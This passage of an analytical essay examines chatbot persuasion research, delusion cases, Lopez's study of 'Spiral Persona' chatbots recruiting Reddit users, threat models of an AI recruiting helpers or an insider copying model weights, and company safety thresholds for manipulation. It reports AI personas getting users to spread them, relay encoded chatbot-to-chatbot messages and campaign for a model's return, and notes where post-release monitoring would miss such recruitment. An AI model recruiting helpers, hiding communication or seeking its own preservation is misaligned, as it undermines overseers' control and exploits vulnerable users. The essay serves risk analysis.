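Whoever writes the instructions doesn't fully control the chatbot's influence either. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote conspiracy theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effectiveness at promoting conspiracy theories dropped by roughly two-thirds, while its effectiveness at debunking them hardly changed. A developer can apparently make a model much better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods.

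People in the delusion cases took far more drastic actions than anyone in the experiments. Eugene Torres, for example, cut off his family. Ethics rules prevent researchers from testing comparable actions, so they test small ones.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which meant entering their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the study that included professional fundraisers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Chatbots raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered a new chance to donate about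 four and a half months later.

Facts changed opinions most, but a chatbot that concentrated on facts was the least effective of eight at getting people to sign the petition. Opinions also changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

Costello and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked people to draft a social media post about their conspiracy theory. Chatbots that argued for a theory raised belief in it but had little effect on whether people said they would support it publicly. Those that argued against a theory cut the share willing to post in its favor by about 24 percentage points. People may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately believe.

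Neither the cases nor the experiments show a chatbot leading people to a high-stakes action that someone had picked in advance. In the cases, people took high-stakes actions, but no persuader had chosen them. The experiments did involve actions picked in advance, but participants had almost nothing at stake.

### Whether extreme persuasion is a serious threat

The LessWrong review of manipulation by bots concludes that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat at present. The reviewer first looks at research on how people influence each other and finds that most famous techniques have little effect. For example, getting someone to agree to a small request first explains only 2 or 3% of the variation in whether they agree to a larger one. In 59 experiments, political ads moved opinions of candidates by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. The reviewer also found little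 evidence that master manipulators exist.

According to the review, chatbots use the same techniques, but more consistently and with many more people. The reviewer doubts that a misaligned AI, or a person misusing an AI, could rely on these techniques to make people do things they weren't already open to. The reviewer noted that in Akbulut's study, the chatbot affected what people did with real money only in the finance experiment, where about a dollar was at stake.

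The reviewer is more worried about long-term dependence on chatbots. Lonely people turn to them for company, and heavy use seems to make people lonelier, leaving them with fewer friends who might question what the chatbot tells them. The reviewer acknowledges that most of this evidence is correlational, and found no research on whether friends and family can break the cycle.

The comparison with human persuaders is less reassuring than it looks. A shift of 0.049 on a five-point scale is about 1% of the scale's range, while a nine-minute conversation with a chatbot moved people by more than 9%. But the participants were paid to have that conversation, and few people would otherwise choose to discuss tax policy with a chatbot.

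An experiment with a hidden persuader supports the reviewer on this point. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people used a chat platform whose assistant secretly tried to influence their views on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone. After eight weeks, their views had changed little. The assistant had argued its side in only about 1.2 conversations per person, and 56% of participants never heard its arguments. Even when a user wrote something that could have led to the topic, the assistant mentioned UBI only 11% of the time. The experiment shows how hard it is for a persuader to present its arguments in ordinary use, but not what eight weeks of steady persuasion would do.

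The reviewer's argument is weakest on rare cases. Suppose a chatbot took one person in 100,000 from complete disbelief to complete certainty and affected no one else. Its average effect on a 100-point scale would be a thousandth of a point, which no trial could detect. The largest political experiment had 77,000 participants, so it would probably have included at most one such person. Its nine-minute conversations were also nothing like the cases. Brooks, for example, spent more than 10 hours a day on ChatGPT.

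The Brooks and Torres cases, on the other hand, are almost no evidence about the average user. Journalists wrote about them because they were extreme, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without anything similar happening. People who cite such cases as proof that an AI could talk anyone into anything make the opposite mistake from the reviewer. The averages do support the review's narrower claim about reliability, since a persuader who needed to convince one particular person couldn't count on success.

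The reviewer treats extreme persuasion and long dependence as separate dangers, but in the delusion cases they usually occur together, as they did for the young Canadian who confided in "Noah". *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests how this could happen to other users, since people who use an agreeable chatbot may come to find human company harder work. A user who talks only to a chatbot may have no one to disagree with it. In classic experiments the review describes, about a third of people's answers followed a group that was obviously wrong, but only 5 to 10% did when one other person dissented.

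Costello's four experiments provide some evidence against this worry. Across them, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, but people who used it often were harder, which suggests that time spent with chatbots doesn't always make people more persuadable. However, frequent use is not the same as dependence, and experienced users may simply know how often chatbots are wrong.

### What each view implies

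The three views of chatbot-linked delusions make different predictions about each measure of persuasive power.

| | Chatbots amplify | Chatbots induce | User and chatbot build it together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Large only if the user began with a faint version of the belief | Can be large even from no belief at all | Grows as the conversation continues |
| Share | People who already lean toward the idea | Potentially anyone | People who keep talking and developing the idea |
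| Direction | The user's | The chatbot's, or that of whoever instructs it | Hard for anyone to choose in advance |
| Action | Things the user was already inclined to do | Possibly things the user would never have considered | Whatever the shared story comes to require |

The experiments show that chatbots can do more than amplify existing beliefs, because people who opposed a position came to support it. The amplification view could still be right about delusions, which mostly arise with chatbots that aren't arguing for a position. Girgis and Sakata were describing patients, and a study of political opinions doesn't contradict them.

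The evidence on direction and share supports the induction view, but only for ordinary beliefs that people can give up again. Its supporters would need to show that the same ability that changes someone's mind about a policy also convinced Torres he was living in a simulation. The two may be related, since in both settings chatbots make many confident claims that the listener can't check. But Torres talked to ChatGPT for far longer than any study participant did, and it was making claims about him.

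The view that people and chatbots develop delusions together fits the small effects of agreeable chatbots, because one short conversation gives a feedback loop little time to build. It also fits the cases where people's beliefs shifted a great deal, since those conversations went on for weeks. So far the evidence is only consistent with this view, because no experiment has let people and agreeable chatbots develop an idea together for that long.

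The amplification view implies that chatbots have more power to get people to act than its supporters usually suggest. In the petition experiments, the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A chatbot that could only amplify existing views would be poor at winning over opponents, but it might be nearly as good at getting sympathizers to act as one that could also change minds.

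## Whether amplification is enough for recruitment

A recruitment threat model is an account of how an AI, or a person using one, could gain human helpers for a harmful aim. Some accounts of AI catastrophe rely on such helpers because an AI without a body might need people to install equipment, sign for purchases or argue against shutting it down. It would need them less if it controlled enough machines and money, so these accounts mostly concern the years before that happens. Extremist groups also need recruits, and a chatbot could help them look for people to recruit.

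An AI recruiter that can reach millions of people rarely needs any particular one of them, so it can look for those who are already willing. Political campaigns do something similar just before an election, when they stop arguing with opponents and concentrate on getting supporters to vote. People who discuss this danger often picture an AI talking a loyal engineer into betraying an employer, which would take great persuasive skill.

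A willing helper might share the AI's aim, or might be fond of the AI and want to give it whatever it appears to want, without caring much about the aim. Neither kind of helper has to change their mind, so a fairly weak persuader might be enough to recruit them. *What parasitic AI might tell us about LLMs persuasion* calls an AI "nearly superhuman" at a skill when it is faster than 99% of people and more accurate than 80%. An AI recruiter that talks only to sympathetic people could succeed with much less skill than that.

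### What Lopez found on Reddit

The most detailed evidence that users will work on a chatbot's behalf comes from Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published on LessWrong in 2025. To find out what chatbots were doing with the users they had supposedly made psychotic, Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Lopez searched by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work.

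Most of the users did not seem psychotic. Typically, a user's chatbot had taken on a character that claimed to be awake, and the user had begun to promote it. Lopez calls these characters "Spiral Personas" because so many of them talk about spirals. Such cases were almost unknown before January 2025 and surged at the start of April. Nearly all began with GPT-4o. The surge came before OpenAI's overly flattering update in late April, so Lopez puts more of the blame on the March 27 update.

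Users often announced the persona on Reddit in a short introduction followed by a long manifesto that the chatbot had written. Their old interests then faded from their accounts. Within a month or two, many had started projects of a few recurring types:

- "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots
- "spores", files describing one persona, so that it could reappear in a new chat or another company's model
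- websites, Discord servers and Reddit forums devoted to the personas
- manifestos about spirals, recursion and consciousness, many of them meant to enter the training data of future models
- campaigns for AI rights

By July, some accounts contained almost nothing the user had written. Users kept posting when moderators removed their messages. In one case, users relayed a conversation between two chatbots in an encoding that the users presumably could not read. Lopez decoded it and found that the personas endorsed non-violence and the preservation of life. Other personas produced plans for replacing human civilization, which Lopez thought were very silly.

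The users' biggest success was saving GPT-4o. OpenAI retired the model on August 7, 2025, and brought it back a few days later after a campaign by people who missed it, some of whom grieved as if for a friend or lover. Lopez at first thought GPT-4o had been lucky to inspire the campaign, but later became less sure. A simpler explanation is that people who wanted the model back asked it for help with their complaints, and it helped, as it did with nearly everything. That would be amplification, since the users already wanted GPT-4o to return. The model's help still contributed to a result that an AI trying to preserve itself would have aimed for.

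Lopez gives no count of cases, so we can't tell from the study how common they are. It also misses anyone who helped a chatbot without posting about it in public. Lopez found that heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism were the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group of similar Reddit users without personas.

It is also unclear whether the users or the personas started the projects. Lopez thinks the personas did, because most of these users did not seem inclined to start such projects. A user's inclinations are hard to judge from an old Reddit account, and Lopez found few transcripts. In those, the user had often begun with a seed prompt found online, which suggests that the user was hoping for an awakening. Lopez tried several seeds on a version of GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of this kind.

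The study is good evidence that some users will spend months working for a chatbot's apparent interests. But they mostly posted text, and few seem to have risked more than embarrassment.

### Altruists, parasites and text that spreads

Lopez considers most of these personas parasitic because they reinforce the user's false beliefs while getting the user to spread them. nostalgebraist, a commenter on Lopez's post, objected that the users may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to conscious beings in trouble. Their behavior would then be natural, even if they are wrong about the beings. "It just seems like misguided altruism," nostalgebraist wrote. Describing these users without mentioning their beliefs would be like describing Christianity as an odd kind of text that makes people build large halls and read it aloud to each other.

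Lopez agreed that many users act from altruism and curiosity, but replied that a parasite's host can have good motives. An ant infected with cordyceps, a fungus that controls its host's behavior, might feel happy and want to share the feeling. Lopez also thought that many users acted out of self-importance that the chatbot had "seeded and reinforced." Another commenter answered that the self-importance usually came first and the chatbot only strengthened it. Lopez's cases can't settle this dispute between induction and amplification without more transcripts.

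Nostalgebraist's explanation makes the cases look less like illness, but it makes recruitment look easier. A healthy person who believes a conscious being is suffering may well want to help it, and healthy people can hold down jobs and keep promises. But someone who posts a manifesto to comfort a chatbot won't necessarily hurt people for it.

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas accepts the comparison with parasites but argues that the parasite is the pattern of text that spreads from one conversation to the next, not the persona. The persona is a symptom of that pattern, as a cough is a symptom of a virus. Patterns that lead people to copy them become more common, whatever the persona or the user intends. So a persona can sincerely want friendship and peace and still belong to a pattern that harms the people who spread it.

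Douglas expects the harm to depend on how the text spreads. A pattern that relies on a long private relationship needs the user to stay well enough to keep talking, so it gains little if the user ends up in a psychiatric hospital. A pattern that spreads through Reddit can do more damage, because the user has to function only long enough to post. Visibly unwell people still make poor advocates, though a public breakdown does attract attention. A pattern that spreads through training data can do the most damage, since one upload may be enough to spread it. The outcome most relevant to recruitment is what Douglas calls a bad trajectory, in which personas make users as devoted as possible while leaving them able to function socially.

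Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear by late 2026, some suited to private relationships and others to particular websites. He wrote that if the personas still looked much alike by then, that would be evidence against strong selection. That date has arrived, so repeating Lopez's search would be a fair test. One reason to doubt the prediction is that the seeds may carry very little information. A commenter on Lopez's post suggested that a seed may only trigger a tendency the model already has, which would leave little for selection to improve.

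If Douglas is right, the people Lopez found gave up their evenings to spread text that nobody had designed to recruit them. But selection favors text that gets people to copy it, and most harmful plans would need people to do something else, often at a particular time and place.

### From a billion users to a few helpers

If a billion people use chatbots and 1 in 100,000 of them becomes psychotic each year as a result, that is 10,000 people a year. The rate is Scott Alexander's strict estimate from a survey of his readers. It is rough, so the real number could easily be several times higher or lower.

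The strict rate is also a poor measure of potential recruits because it leaves out two groups a recruiter would have no reason to exclude: people who already had a psychotic illness or a major risk factor, and people who became eccentric without becoming psychotic. Alexander's broader rate of 1 in 10,000 gives 100,000 people a year, and even that may not cover most of the users Lopez studied. But people recover, so fewer are affected at any given time than over a year. If an episode lasts three months on average, only about 2,500 of the 10,000 people a year counted under the strict rate are in one at any given time.

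To help the recruiter, each of the 10,000 would also need a belief that happens to serve the recruiter's aim, a willingness to act on it, the ability to do what the recruiter needs, enough reliability to finish the job, and the discretion to keep it secret. Nobody has measured how many people would meet these conditions, so the table uses two invented shares to show how much the answer depends on the share.

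| Condition | People left if 1 in 10 meets each further condition | People left if 1 in 2 meets each further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-linked psychosis | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Useful belief | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Willingness to act | 100 | 2,500 |
| Ability | 10 | 1,250 |
| Reliability | 1 | 625 |
| Secrecy | 0.1 | about 310 |

The results range from one helper every ten years to about 310 a year. The two guesses differ only by a factor of five at each step, but this compounds to a factor of more than 3,000 over five steps. It is a mistake to quote the 10,000 as a number of potential recruits without applying these steps, or to assume without evidence that the shares are low enough to shrink it to nothing.

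The cases give some idea of which conditions are hard to meet. Many of the people acted on their beliefs, although journalists and courts hear mostly about those who did. Secrecy looks much rarer. Allan Brooks wrote to the National Security Agency and the Canadian police, and Lopez's users posted so often that moderators removed them.

The conditions are also correlated, so multiplying their separate shares can mislead. Going without sleep and feeling chosen for a mission may make a person more willing to act, but probably also less reliable and less discreet. If so, fewer people meet all five conditions than the table implies.

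Some tasks don't require all five. A public campaign needs no secrecy and little skill, so the relevant figure is the one after "willingness to act", between 100 and 2,500 people a year. The campaign for GPT-4o was one such task, and it could also draw on people who were mentally well.

### Scattered aims and the choice of people

Amplification gives a recruiter no control over what people want, which is the main argument against it as a means of recruitment. A chatbot that agrees with everyone strengthens hostility to AI as readily as devotion to it. In one rare case, a chatbot encouraged a man who then carried out a dangerous plan. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, but the plan was his own and would have been useless to almost any recruiter. Another user, in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, was loyal to an AI girlfriend and wanted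 to kill people at an AI company because of her. His loyalty would have harmed an AI that depended on that company.

People in a crisis are also poor helpers. In the comments on Lopez's post, one reader described being in an altered state from April to late June, which began while studying AI personas. The reader had boundless energy, ate little and hardly slept. That energy might have been useful to a recruiter, but the reader put it into blog posts about an impossible theory of physics and an angry, profanity-filled podcast. Friends and relatives also tend to notice such changes. The British patient who believed that his brain had been perfected was taken to hospital by his partner and a friend.

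A recruiter who can choose whom to talk to avoids the problem of scattered aims. Suppose one person in a million already shares the recruiter's aim. Among a billion users, that is 1,000 people. If 1% of them would act on it unprompted, there are 10 potential helpers. If a chatbot's encouragement raises that to 3%, there are 30, and none of the extra 20 had to be persuaded of the aim. They also don't have to be psychotic, so they may be much more reliable than the people in the table above.

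This example works only if someone selects the recruits. A sycophantic chatbot talks to each user separately and encourages all of them, including those who would report the plan to the police. To find the right 1,000, a recruiter would need to see what a great many people tell their chatbots and recognize who was sincere. The company that runs the chatbot, or an AI with access to its records, might be able to do this, but an outsider would find it much harder.

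The recruiter would then have to steer a sympathizer toward a particular act. In the petition experiments, chatbots did get sympathizers to do something researchers had chosen, but it was only signing a petition. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, by the research group FAR.AI, shows that some models will at least try to persuade people to do much worse. When the researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to persuade a user to join the terrorist group ISIS, it produced empathic and coercive arguments. They were measuring whether models would try, so the result doesn't show whether anyone would have joined.

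Amplification alone may be enough to recruit people for one aim, keeping the chatbot running. People who talk to an agreeable chatbot every day often become attached to it, so many heavy users want to keep it even if they share no other beliefs. Nobody has to select them or give them the idea. Lopez's users started with a wide variety of views, and many ended up storing personas, campaigning for AI rights or mourning GPT-4o. This support was open and mostly harmless, and some users may have had good reasons to miss the product. It would matter more if a company had to withdraw a dangerous model quickly and many customers objected.

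### One person inside an AI company

A recruiter might need only one helper with the right job, who could matter more than thousands of other affected users. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, worries that someone at a leading AI company could fall in love with a chatbot, become delusional through using one, or acquire a Spiral Persona. That person might then try to copy the model out of the company or help the persona spread. Demski is most concerned about people in leadership, but thinks anyone with access could be dangerous.

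Demski's concern began with an unconfirmed rumor about an unnamed senior person, so it is not evidence that this has happened. The rates above give a rough idea of how likely it is. Suppose 10,000 people (another invented number) at AI companies have access that a recruiter would value. Alexander's strict rate implies one new case among them every ten years, and his broader rate implies one a year. These employees probably use chatbots more than most people. They also know more about how chatbots work, but so did Ms. A, who came to believe she was in touch with her dead brother.

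An insider already has the ability that most affected users lack, which removes one of the largest reductions in the table. Reliability and secrecy would still be obstacles, because colleagues might notice a change and companies have controls that one person can't easily get around. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company protects the weights of unreleased models with measures such as keeping detailed logs and requiring more than one person to approve access. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copied them could run the model elsewhere.

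Such controls are less useful against a person with authority. An executive who became devoted to a model could keep it in service or dismiss reports of harm without breaking any rule. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough for now for dealing with employees who might misuse its models. But a background check at hiring can't detect a belief that someone acquires later.

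### What company thresholds would register

Google is one of the few companies that have defined a danger level for manipulation. A model reaches that level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if severe harm could reasonably be expected to follow. Google calls this level exploratory. It also tracks a lower level, at which the harm would be significant but not severe, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not for manipulation.

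Google's definition could cover a small minority, because it depends on the harm rather than on how many people the model persuades. It also refers to change "over the course of interactions", which could include conversations that go on for weeks. However, "systematically" suggests an effect that someone could produce reliably, and chatbot-linked delusions are neither planned nor reliably produced. Google also classes manipulation as a misuse risk, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. An AI that gathered helpers for itself would fall under misalignment instead. Google's early warning level for misalignment concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight, and a chatbot could win devoted supporters without being good at either.

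Google's tests would probably miss a rare effect. Google DeepMind (2026) describes randomized trials that measure how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it. The main trial, by Akbulut and colleagues, had far fewer participants than the largest political experiment, and even that experiment was too small to detect an extreme effect on 1 person in 100,000.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) concluded that the model was more manipulative than the non-AI comparison but not significantly more so than earlier models, and that it had not reached even the alert level below the threshold. That is useful information about the average user. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still includes a manipulation assessment, now with independent testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks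 and weapons, but none on manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities xAI assesses.

OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it announced that it would handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, its main system for tracking severe risks. It would rely instead on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous safety researcher thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than, say, help with a biological weapon.

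OpenAI's newer governance framework includes harmful manipulation but sets no levels for it, whereas it sets three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI describes the danger mainly as influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Its definition of severe harm includes a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Ten thousand people who each became psychotic at home would not be a single incident, even if more than 50 of them died. If one of them helped carry out an attack that killed more than 50 people, the attack would count, but probably as a cyberattack or weapons case.

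OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better for manipulation than testing beforehand. It has a point about rare effects, because a company can observe hundreds of millions of users, while the largest trials have tens of thousands of participants. But an investigator looking for a coordinated campaign would expect many accounts pushing the same message. That search could miss a user and a chatbot who encourage each other every night, because they use one account and their messages may not resemble anyone else's.
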